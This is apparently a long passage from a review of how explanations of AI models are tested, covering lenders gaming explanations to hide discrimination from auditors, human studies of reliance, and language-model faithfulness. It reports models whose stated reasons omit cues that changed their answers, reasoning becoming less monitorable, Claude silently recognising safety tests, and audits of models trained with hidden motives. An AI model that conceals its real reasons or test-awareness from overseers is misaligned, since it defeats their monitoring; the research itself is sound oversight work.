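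An owner can also choose among true explanations. In an example from Hinns and colleagues, a lender refuses Alice a loan and tells her, truthfully, that it would have accepted her if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. It would also have accepted her if she had been a man. The lender claims to prefer explanations that change the fewest features, so it should have given her the second explanation.

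Auditors would struggle to detect this, because the lender can choose its selection rule after seeing the candidate explanations. In a second example, the explanation that changes the fewest features involves gender. If the lender instead ranks explanations by the size of the changes, one that leaves gender unchanged comes first, with a distance of 1.025 compared with 1.044. Both rules are standard. Hinns and colleagues found in experiments that ordinary variation between valid explanations was often larger than the effect of selecting them dishonestly, so even an auditor with full access to the procedure could fail to detect the manipulation.

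*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that this freedom is inherent when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. The provider can choose the method, its settings and sometimes the reference data, and does not have to target a particular method to get an explanation that nobody can effectively contest. In the simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, changing only the reference group often changed the main reason given for a refusal.

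### What this means for audits

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes a 2022 proof that an owner can make an unfair model look fair, even when outsiders can see its predictions, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model. It also reports a 2023 result that detecting such deception is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. These results limit what explanations can guarantee in general, but auditors may still catch a particular lender, and the review accepts that audits of explanations can still be useful.

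An auditor should therefore test the model's decisions directly. Changing only the recorded gender in Alice's file and rerunning the model would reveal the problem. This test would not detect a model that ignores gender but uses something closely related to it, so the auditor should also compare decisions for men and women with similar finances. Both tests require the model that the lender actually uses, and the auditor can check that they have the right one by seeing whether it reproduces past decisions.

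If explanations form part of the audit, the lender should commit to the method, the reference data, the number of runs and the rule for choosing among several valid explanations before seeing any results. Hinns and colleagues also prioritise reproducible, standardised procedures over detecting manipulation afterwards, though they caution that reproducing one explanation does not prove that the lender disclosed the others. Hwang, Bell and colleagues add that audits should cover how the lender prepared its data. The auditor therefore needs the original records, because exact ages cannot be recovered from a file that contains only age brackets.

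An innocent-looking explanation from the lender is weak evidence of fairness, since a lender that discriminates would try to produce one too. An explanation that gives weight to gender deserves more attention, because the lender had no reason to invent it. It could still be an artefact of unrealistic inputs, so the auditor should check it by running the model on real applicants' files.

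## Testing explanations with people

An explanation can be faithful and stable and still not help the person who reads it. A loan officer, for example, may misread it, ignore it, or already know everything in it. Testing whether an explanation helps requires an experiment with people, and researchers use three main designs.

| Design | What participants do | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
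|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the model's output | People can anticipate the model on cases like the ones tested | Whether they know how it works or would make better decisions with it |
| Decision | Make a decision with the model's advice | The explanation improves decisions on this task | Whether the explanation is true of the model |
| Rating | Score the explanation for clarity, usefulness or trust | People find it readable and acceptable | Whether they understood anything |

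The design of the experiment should match what the explanation is required to help people do. The auditor of the toy credit model has to state the model's score for every combination of problems, so the test should be a simulation experiment. The loan officer has to find refusals that rest on a wrong entry in the file, so the test should be a decision experiment.

### Why the control group needs the model's output

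In a decision experiment, one group sees the model's advice with an explanation. If the comparison group sees neither, the evaluator cannot tell whether an improvement comes from the explanation or from the advice.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of a model's answer from the effect of its explanation by revealing them one at a time. Each of the 27 participants solved up to 16 visual puzzles that involved finding the missing panel in a pattern. They first answered alone, and could then change their answer after seeing the model's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy was 37.0% at first, 49.8% after the model's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Comparing only the first and last figures would wrongly credit the explanations with a gain of almost 12 points, all of which came from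 the model's answer.

The control group's screen should also look as similar as possible to the other groups' screens. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, every participant saw the model's verdict on a claim and its percentage certainty. Two groups also read an explanation, while the control group read a sentence that restated the verdict and certainty. This kept the layout the same, although the control group had less to read.

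Simulation experiments need a different control, because showing participants the model's output for a test case would give away the answer. Instead, both groups can study the same earlier cases with the model's outputs, with only one group also seeing explanations of those outputs.

### Predicting the model's output

Besides forward simulation, researchers use a version of counterfactual simulation that differs slightly from Doshi-Velez and Kim's. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a test in which participants see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed input. For the toy model, an evaluator could show participants the applicant with all three problems, the score of 0.9 and the Shapley attribution, then ask what the score would be without the high debt. Anyone who subtracts the 0.35 attributed to high debt will answer 0.55, but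 the correct answer is 0.9.

The evaluator scores these predictions against the model's output, even when that output is wrong. In the bird-recognition experiment in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a participant could identify the bird correctly and still fail to predict the model's mistake. When a model is accurate, people can score well without using the explanations. If a lender's model is right 90% of the time, a loan officer who ignores the explanations and always gives the right answer will correctly predict 90% of its outputs. The useful measure is therefore the difference in prediction accuracy between people with and without the explanation, on a set of cases that includes plenty of the model's errors.

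Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided the problem by inventing a task where prior knowledge didn't help. Their 200 participants looked at wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would label each one A or B. The label depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained an added peak or an added valley, but random movement produced similar bumps elsewhere. A heat map was meant to mark the right stretch. One group's maps were correctly placed, and the researchers shifted the other groups' maps to cover only 85%, 70% or 55% of it. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the labels of 20 more without it, a test on which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

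| Share of the right stretch covered | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants' accuracy was clearly lower when the maps were 70% correct than when they were fully correct, but reducing correctness to 55% made no further meaningful difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. With fully correct maps, some participants predicted very well while others stayed near chance. At 70% and below, nobody scored above 75%. Making a very poor explanation method more faithful may therefore not help users, and even perfect explanations may help only some of them. The exact threshold probably applies only to this task. The labels did not come from a real model, and because no group worked without a heat map, the experiment cannot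 show how much the correct maps helped.

Some participants predicted the labels accurately but described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what the AI used. Similarly, the loan officer who believes the toy model ignores debt is still right about almost every applicant. If people need to know the rule, an evaluator has to ask them to state it or include cases where the likely wrong rules give different answers from the correct one.

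*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used a counterfactual simulation to test whether GPT-4's explanations of its own answers helped 28 people predict what the model, now an older one, would say. Participants saw a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question, first without the explanation and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 predictions in each phase, chance could easily produce that gain in accuracy.

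Participants' written reasons suggest that an explanation helps when it states a criterion that also answers the second question. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The comparison sounded relevant but did not determine GPT-4's next answer.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

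The best summary of the decision experiments is Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, which combines the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, participants made decisions that were either right or wrong, and each participant worked under only one condition. Haag expressed each effect in standard deviations, by dividing the difference between two groups' average accuracy by the spread among participants.

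| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanations, against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with explanations, against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| The same, feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| The same, similar examples from the data | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
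| The same, counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

If loan officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 would mean about five more correct decisions per 100, and an effect of 0.09 about one more. Most of the benefit seems to come from the advice, but subtracting one figure from the other gives only a rough estimate because the two comparisons draw on partly different studies.

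Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag judged each study's risk of bias, partly by how the researchers assigned people to groups and whether they might have reported results selectively. The effect was larger in studies with a higher risk and was not statistically significant in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant. Haag was fairly lenient, counting a study as low risk if its only fault was the lack of an analysis plan written in advance.

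Only feature attributions had a significant effect. This does not show that they work better than the other kinds of explanation, because the intervals overlap heavily and the differences between the kinds were not significant. The experiments also asked participants to classify cases, so they did not test counterfactual explanations at what they do best, which is telling someone, such as a refused applicant, what to change.

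Haag found moderate variation between the studies' results, which matters because an average near zero can include both systems that help and systems that do harm. Most of the variation came from a handful of unusual results, though, and removing them left the average almost unchanged at 0.10. A lender should therefore expect a small effect from adding explanations to its model's advice, and should test its own system before assuming a larger one.

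### How many people a study needs

Small effects require large studies. For two equal groups of people, a standard approximation is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The number 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

| Effect to detect | People per group |
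|---|---|
| 0.52 (against no support) | about 60 |
| 0.28 (studies at high risk of bias) | about 200 |
| 0.09 (against advice alone) | about 1,940 |
| 0.05 (studies at low risk of bias) | about 6,300 |

Few explanation studies are close to this size. With 70 people per group, as in *Show me the evidence*, an evaluator would detect an effect of 0.09 only about 8% of the time, so a result of "no significant difference" is only weak evidence against a small effect. The observed effect would also have to reach about 0.33 to count as significant. If the true effect is 0.09, every significant result in favour of the explanations will therefore exaggerate it at least threefold.

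A lender with 40 loan officers cannot run a study of this size, but it may not need to. It should first decide the smallest improvement that would justify the cost of the explanations, because the study only has to be large enough to detect that. In an earlier example, officers who saw only the score and the file caught 78% of wrong refusals, and the pass mark was 80%. Confirming a rise from 78% to 80% would take about 6,500 wrong refusals per group, even if every decision were independent of the others. Confirming a rise from 60% to 80% would take about 80 wrong refusals per group.

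The lender can also get more data from each officer. Having each one review many files makes the measurement of that officer's accuracy less noisy. Having each one work both with and without explanations keeps differences between officers, which are often large, from distorting the comparison. But officers may learn something from the explanations and still use it when working without them. Half of them should therefore start without explanations, and the lender should check whether the order made a difference. Haag excluded studies of this kind because such learning makes their results hard to combine with those of other studies.

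To show that a cheaper or simpler explanation does no harm, the lender needs a margin, meaning the smallest loss that would matter. Baer and colleagues set theirs before collecting data, at 10 percentage points, or two more errors in 20 predictions. This let them distinguish evidence of no meaningful loss, which they found between 70% and 55%, from an inconclusive result, which they got between 100% and 85%.

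### Relying on wrong advice

Average accuracy can hide a change in how people use advice. Appropriate reliance means following the model's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. An evaluator has to measure the two separately. In an invented example, a model gives the right recommendation on 70 of 100 loan applications and the wrong one on 30, and a loan officer decides each case.

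| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 56 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 56 + 15 = 71 |
| Advice with explanations | 60 of 70 | 19 of 30 | 60 + 11 = 71 |

The explanations make the officer follow the model in 79 cases instead of 71, but the officer's accuracy stays the same. The officer accepts 63% of the wrong recommendations instead of 50%. If the lender employs the officer mainly to catch the model's mistakes, the explanations have made the officer worse at the job.

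Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found a similar pattern among 320 people. Participants read a short description of a person and decided either whether the person earned more than a set amount or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a language model that was right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, and the other groups also read an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned the right answer after each one.

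Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, although the researchers had predicted that persuasive explanations would lower it. Reliance on the model did differ, and people who read neutral explanations followed it significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction. The extremely persuasive style had less effect on reliance, perhaps because its exaggerated language put readers off.

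The researchers then separated right predictions from wrong ones and found that explanations had increased reliance on the wrong ones at least as much as on the right ones. They had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the result for overall reliance, but it would explain why following a fairly accurate model more often did not improve accuracy. They also produced explanations with newer models and found the text similar enough that they would not expect very different results.

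In their second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 new participants ten visual puzzles each, six that the model had answered correctly and four that it had answered incorrectly. People without any help solved 24.6%. The four groups that saw the model's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and also seeing a written explanation, a heat map or the model's probability for each option made no significant difference. When the model was wrong, people with written explanations found the right answer only 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw probabilities. With 20 people per group, this difference narrowly missed significance.

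The third experiment had the opposite result. Another 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, again with a model that was right 60% of the time.

| What participants saw with the model's answer | Right advice followed | Recovery from wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
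| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's explanations made participants more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. The participants who saw these explanations were the only group to do better than the model alone, but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

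One plausible reason for the difference is that readers can check a written argument against a written question line by line, but find it harder to compare a description of a visual pattern with the picture. The experiments also used different language models, so the task may not be the only cause. The LSAT result is evidence that the explanations were useful, but not that they were faithful, because an explanation that contains a good argument can help people reach the right answer without describing how the model reached its own.

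Other attempts to improve reliance have had equally mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance directly, most of them with members of the public instead of experts. They found that interventions, such as adding explanations, improved appropriate reliance in seven experiments, worsened it in five, and had no clear effect in six.

### Why ratings mislead

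Ratings are easy to collect, and they can show that a letter is confusing or that officers will refuse to use a tool. But they are poor evidence of understanding, because readers usually cannot tell whether the explanation they are rating is true.

Baer and colleagues found that participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their ability to predict the labels only in the group with fully correct heat maps. The ratings were therefore informative only when the explanations were already correct, and someone evaluating a real model does not know whether they are.

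Confidence can mislead in the same way. In the staged puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, seeing the model's answer helped participants, but their average confidence stayed level. It rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw the explanation, which did not help them. In *Show me the evidence*, the control group was given a restatement of the model's verdict instead of a real explanation. Both groups with real explanations rated them more helpful than the control group rated the restatement. But they followed the model about as often as the control group did, and were no better at telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

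Trust ratings are also limited because they measure an attitude, not whether people rely on the system. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system because it agrees with them, or distrust one that they have no choice but to use. A high trust rating is a good result only if the system is trustworthy.

Ratings sometimes agree with performance. In the LSAT experiment, people rated the language model's explanations highest for understanding, clarity and trust, and also made the best decisions with them. In the visual puzzles, people rated probabilities highest, but these did not significantly improve accuracy. An evaluator with only the ratings could not have known that they matched performance in the first experiment but not in the second.

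A better use of self-reports is to ask participants how confident they are in each answer and check whether they are more confident when they are right. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, people who saw one method's explanations reported an average confidence of 2.95 out of 4 when they were right and 2.32 when they were wrong. They had some sense of when they might be wrong, which would help a loan officer decide which files to recheck.

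### Language models as stand-ins for people

Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, some researchers use a language model in place of human participants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes simulatability tests in which a second model predicts the first model's outputs, with and without the explanation. However, a language model may respond to explanations very differently from a person.

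Hong and Roth tested explanations with both people and language models. Explanations raised people's accuracy by 2 percentage points, a weaker language model's by about 30 points on average, and a stronger one's by about 15. The comparison is inexact because people worked on only a subset of the questions, and the language models first judged whether an answer could be inferred, so part of their gain may come from attempting more questions. But even on the questions that people had answered, the language model's yes/no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

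Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, reported the more basic problem that language models standing in for people may hardly need the explanations. In their tests, these stand-ins predicted how a smaller model would classify texts such as film reviews and short biographies. The smaller model had misclassified half of the test cases, so a stand-in that classified every text correctly would score 50%.

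On several datasets, the stand-ins scored above 70% when they had only a description of the task and the names of the classes. To score this high, they must have made at least 40% of the smaller model's mistakes. This is probably because the same texts are hard for both to classify. Explanations added little to these scores. In one comparison, a method described the concept behind the class "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed "scholarship" and "professor". Both methods had the same average score on that set of professions.

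Poché and colleagues showed that hiding the class names creates another shortcut. The stand-in then has to predict "Class 0" or "Class 1", which is meant to stop it from relying on prior information about dentists and surgeons. They invented an explanation that only names the class, for example by associating Class 0 with the word "surgeon". It reveals nothing about how the smaller model works, but it scored higher than every genuine concept-based method because the stand-in could use it to match the labels to the professions and then classify the texts itself.

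The paper does not conclude that stand-ins ignore explanations altogether. Explanations made more difference on a harder task that involved easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, and one of the four language models behaved differently from the other three. The paper recommends including even more of the model's errors, using several language models as stand-ins, and always testing an explanation that merely leaks the labels. If that explanation ranks first, the ranking is not measuring what it should. Experiments with people need similar precautions, since a person can also judge a film review without reading the explanation.

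Language models can also rate explanations in place of people. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 score explanations from five methods on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and actionability (how far an explanation helps someone take the right next step). The model scored them in the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. The researchers then asked 48 people to rate six explanations of predictions about a single telephone customer.

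Across 32 pairs of average ratings, the correlation between people and the language model was 0.693. The pairs come from only four explanations, each rated on eight qualities, so much of the agreement could arise because both people and the model generally rate explanations higher on clarity than on actionability. That kind of agreement would not help a lender choose between two explanations.

For that choice, the lender needs agreement within a single quality. For actionability, the correlation was −0.894, so the language model tended to give its lowest ratings to the explanations people found most useful for deciding what to do. For simplicity and transparency, the two rankings agreed perfectly. With only four explanations, a perfect match happens by chance one time in 24, so none of these three results is reliable.

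The faithfulness ratings are harder to defend. GPT-5.4 received the explanation and some background information but could not run the model being explained. Its faithfulness ratings barely correlated (−0.127) with the results of a test that removes the highest-ranked features and measures the change in output. They were closely related to stability, perhaps because SHAP explanations were both more stable and more highly rated than LIME explanations. A judge without access to the model can rate only how faithful an explanation looks, which is closer to rating its plausibility.

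Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues reasonably recommend using language models to screen large numbers of explanations, but not to replace people. A lender could use a language model to find confusing or contradictory letters before recruiting participants, as long as it does not report the language model's scores as evidence that applicants understood the letters.

### Explanations with other purposes

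Developers of explanation tools could fairly object that most of these experiments measure the wrong thing. The experiments test whether people make more accurate decisions while looking at an explanation, but explanations may also help people learn a task, find faults in a model or challenge a decision. Haag acknowledges part of this. The meta-analysis excluded studies that gave people explanations only after a task, to help with the next one, and studies that had people predict the model's output. It also did not measure decision time, mental effort or long-term learning.

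The reply is right about the scope of the 0.09 effect. Haag's result does not predict whether attributions will help a developer find a planted fault in the toy model, because the developer is not classifying applicants with the model's advice. But the benefits of explanations for these other purposes should not be treated as established. Each purpose needs its own experiment, with a control group that again gets everything except the explanation.

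To measure whether explanations help people learn, the evaluator should test them later, without the model. Loan officers could review files for a month with or without explanations and then assess new files on their own. Explanations could also impair learning. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues on recognising architectural styles, in which incorrect explanations left people worse at the task after the AI's help had ended.

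To test whether explanations help with debugging, an evaluator could ask developers to sort working copies of the model from faulty ones. Half of the developers would see only inputs and outputs, while the rest would also see explanations. The evaluator should record both time and accuracy, since an explanation that halves the time is valuable even if accuracy stays the same.

To test whether explanations help people seek redress, the evaluator could give participants a mock credit file and a refusal letter, with a wrong entry planted in some of the files. One group's letter would give reasons, while the other's would give only the decision and instructions for appealing. The main result would be how many people with a wrong entry find it and challenge it. The evaluator should also count challenges from people whose files are correct, because if everyone appeals, the letter has not helped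 people tell a wrong refusal from a right one. Mock files cannot show whether real applicants would have the time, documents or confidence to appeal, which is one reason to involve real applicants in judging the letters.

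## Testing explanations of large language models

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a large language model that reads each applicant's file and recommends approval or refusal. The lender can ask the model for its reasons or read the reasoning it wrote before answering. Researchers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes the file. The model's own explanations are easy to read but may be false. Activations are part of the actual computation, but researchers have to translate them into words, and that translation may also be false.

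### Why a fluent account may be unfaithful

A language model writes explanations the way it writes everything else, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word given the text so far. This process doesn't guarantee that an explanation matches the computation behind the model's answer. Suppose a loan officer asks why the model recommended refusing an applicant with high debt. The model can write convincingly about the debt, because people often give that reason for refusals, whether or not the debt affected its recommendation.

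A model's chain-of-thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, is more likely to be faithful because the model processes that text when it produces the answer. But the file can also influence the answer directly, through activations that are never expressed in words. Hong and Roth cite earlier experiments in which researchers altered a model's written reasoning and its answers stayed the same.

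### The hint test

The standard test of a self-explanation plants a cue whose effect the evaluator can measure:

1. Ask the question several times without the cue.
2. Add a cue that points to a particular answer, and ask again.
3. Where the cue changed the answer, check whether the model's reasons mention it.

The lender could add a broker's remark, "I expect this one to be refused", to files and change nothing else. The table shows invented results for 60 files that the model recommends refusing when they include the remark.

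| | Reasons mention the remark | Reasons do not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| The remark changed the recommendation | 5 | 15 |
| The model recommends refusal without it too | 2 | 38 |

The model discloses the remark's influence in only 5 of 20 cases. The evaluator also needs the second row, because a model that mentioned every remark would score perfectly on the first row while giving false reasons in 40 other letters.

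A more direct version of the test asks the model whether the cue mattered, as Adam Karvonen and colleagues did in *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026). They added the user's opinion to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and added cues such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)" to multiple-choice exam questions. The model answered each question ten times with the cue and ten times without it. The researchers counted the cue as influential if it raised the rate of answers matching it by at least 50 percentage points, and as not influential if the rate changed by at most 15. They then showed the model one of its answers and asked whether removing the cue would change the answer.

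Each set contained 150 cases in which the cue was influential and 150 in which it was not. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered yes at least 99% of the time in both kinds of case. Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, never answered yes about the user's opinion. On the exam questions, it answered yes for 19% of the influential cues and 1% of the others. Only this last result was better than guessing, and the model still missed most of the cues that had changed its answer.

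A good result on the hint test may not carry over to ordinary questions, because the test covers one known cue and one expected effect. *Would this change your answer?* cites a training method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points on hints but by only 2 points on a more general set of benchmark questions.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

Counterfactual simulation covers more kinds of explanation. A predictor guesses the model's answer to an altered question, with and without an explanation. Two 2026 studies by Hong and Roth used language models as predictors, which has the drawbacks of substituting models for people.

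In January, Hong and Roth tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 on yes/no questions that require general knowledge. They altered the questions in several controlled ways, such as changing "a car" to "a sports car" in "Could a cheetah outrun a car?", and also had language models write follow-up questions freely. The gains averaged about 30 percentage points for a weaker predictor and 15 for a stronger one, and were almost the same for reasoning written before the answer as for explanations written after it.

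The gain depended on the altered questions as well as the explanations. When the researchers added relevant facts to a question, the stronger predictor was already right 62.7% of the time without an explanation, compared with 40.5% for the weaker one. An evaluator who used only such questions would have concluded that explanations were much less useful to the stronger predictor.

The June study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single Wikipedia passage. Some questions had no answer in the passage. GPT-5-mini predicted how three small open models would answer. The table shows the gain, in percentage points, in how often its prediction exactly matched the model's answer.

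| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence with key words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential text reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

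The researchers found the influential text with feature attribution, altering the passage and observing the effect. A plain template that quoted the top sentence helped far more than a fluent rewording of the attribution results. Adding key words to the sentence reduced the benefit, although those words also came from the attribution results.

Written reasoning did best, but much of its advantage may come from information about the passage rather than the model. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which any competent reader of the passage could have pointed out. GPT-5-mini then correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded.

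The researchers checked for this by having GPT-5-mini use one model's reasoning to predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning still produced an average gain of 18.2 points for other models' answers, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own, so roughly three-quarters of the gain did not depend on whose reasoning it was. Evaluators should include this control because only the remaining quarter is evidence that the reasoning describes the particular model.

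The two studies reach different conclusions about whether reasoning written before an answer is more useful than an explanation written after it. The January questions required only a yes or no, while the June questions required an exact phrase or a refusal to answer, so written reasoning could reveal more in the June study. A lender should run the test on its own task before choosing which to show its loan officers.

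### Reasoning that the model does not write down

Newer models appear to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that people who read it are less able to catch problems.

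These findings show that the written steps can be a less complete record, not that they are false. If the text doesn't mention a bad reason, that is therefore weaker evidence that the model did not act on one. *Would this change your answer?* also reports cases in which reasoning models behaved unexpectedly and the cause was not easy to predict from their written reasoning. Some of that reasoning was unfaithful, even though nobody had planted a hint.

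### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers use several tools to make activations readable. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a few features from a large learned collection. Another model usually labels each feature based on the texts that activate it most. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "What does the model expect the user to ask next?" Training it requires examples for which researchers already know the answer.

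A natural-language autoencoder does not need known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The pair improves when the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

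A value of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 means it is perfect. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text, which gave a value of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can allow a good reconstruction and still contain false claims. For a prompt about a rhyming couplet, one description falsely claimed that the text included the words "Wearing my white jacket". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were usually right about the general theme even when the details were wrong, and that claims repeated across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Readers can check claims about the prompt against its text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way.

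Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports using the method to look for cases where Claude recognises a safety test without mentioning it. In one test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files, the method's descriptions suggested 16% of the time that Claude recognised the test, although Claude never said so. The figure was 26% on a well-known coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations.

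Nobody can compare these figures with a true answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the signs of recognition became rarer when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. The signs did become rarer, which supports their interpretation, but the same pattern could appear if the descriptions reflected how artificial the scenario looked, whether or not that affected Claude's behaviour.

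### Switching parts off and swapping them

Researchers have to change an internal pattern to find out whether it affects the output. Suppose a neural network gives the same scores as the toy credit formula, and a researcher proposes that one internal unit detects high debt. Switching that unit off for an applicant with high debt and a short history lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.2, as the researcher would expect. But switching off a unit that detects either high debt or missed payments would produce the same result.

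The researcher can distinguish the two possibilities by running the network on a second applicant, whose only problem is missed payments, and copying the unit's value into the computation for the first applicant. If the unit detects only debt, the copied value is 0 and the score falls to 0.2. If it detects either problem, the copied value is 1 and the score stays at 0.9. A good test therefore uses a change for which rival explanations predict different outputs.

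Researchers apply the same approach to language models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions. When each question came with a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The researchers traced the errors to internal features for harm and refusal, which together kept the model from using the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

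This is good evidence that the feature contributes to the errors on these questions, but weaker evidence for the exact mechanism the researchers proposed, since suppressing refusal might restore correct answers in other ways. They present the work as preliminary.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a description of a model's activation by editing it. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and converted both versions back into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. When they added it at sufficient strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the change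 worked only about half the time. The description therefore captured something that influenced the rhyme, though probably not the whole plan.

### Auditing games

Auditing games test whether a tool would help someone investigate a model with an unknown problem, which tests of single mechanisms do not show. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour or motive, then ask an auditor, either a person or an AI agent, to find it. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can measure how much a tool helps by comparing auditors with and without it.

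In one such game, Anthropic used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a single hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. The auditor had to find that motive without seeing the training data. Auditors with natural-language autoencoders succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors without them, even those who had other interpretability tools.

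In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that the simpler method of examining individual neurons, the basic units of a network, also helps an auditor discover hidden behaviours planted in models through additional training. It is unclear whether tools that find planted behaviours can also explain behaviours that arise on their own.

### CHIVE: explaining behaviour in ordinary conversations

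Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to answer that question. *Would this change your answer?* describes its four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt, and writes a yes/no question for detecting it. That question stays the same for the rest of the investigation.
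3. **Investigate.** An AI agent edits the prompt, collects new answers and measures how the rate of the behaviour changes. It usually runs 10 to 15 of these experiments, including some that test rival explanations.
4. **Verify.** A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and the researchers keep only the investigations with high scores.

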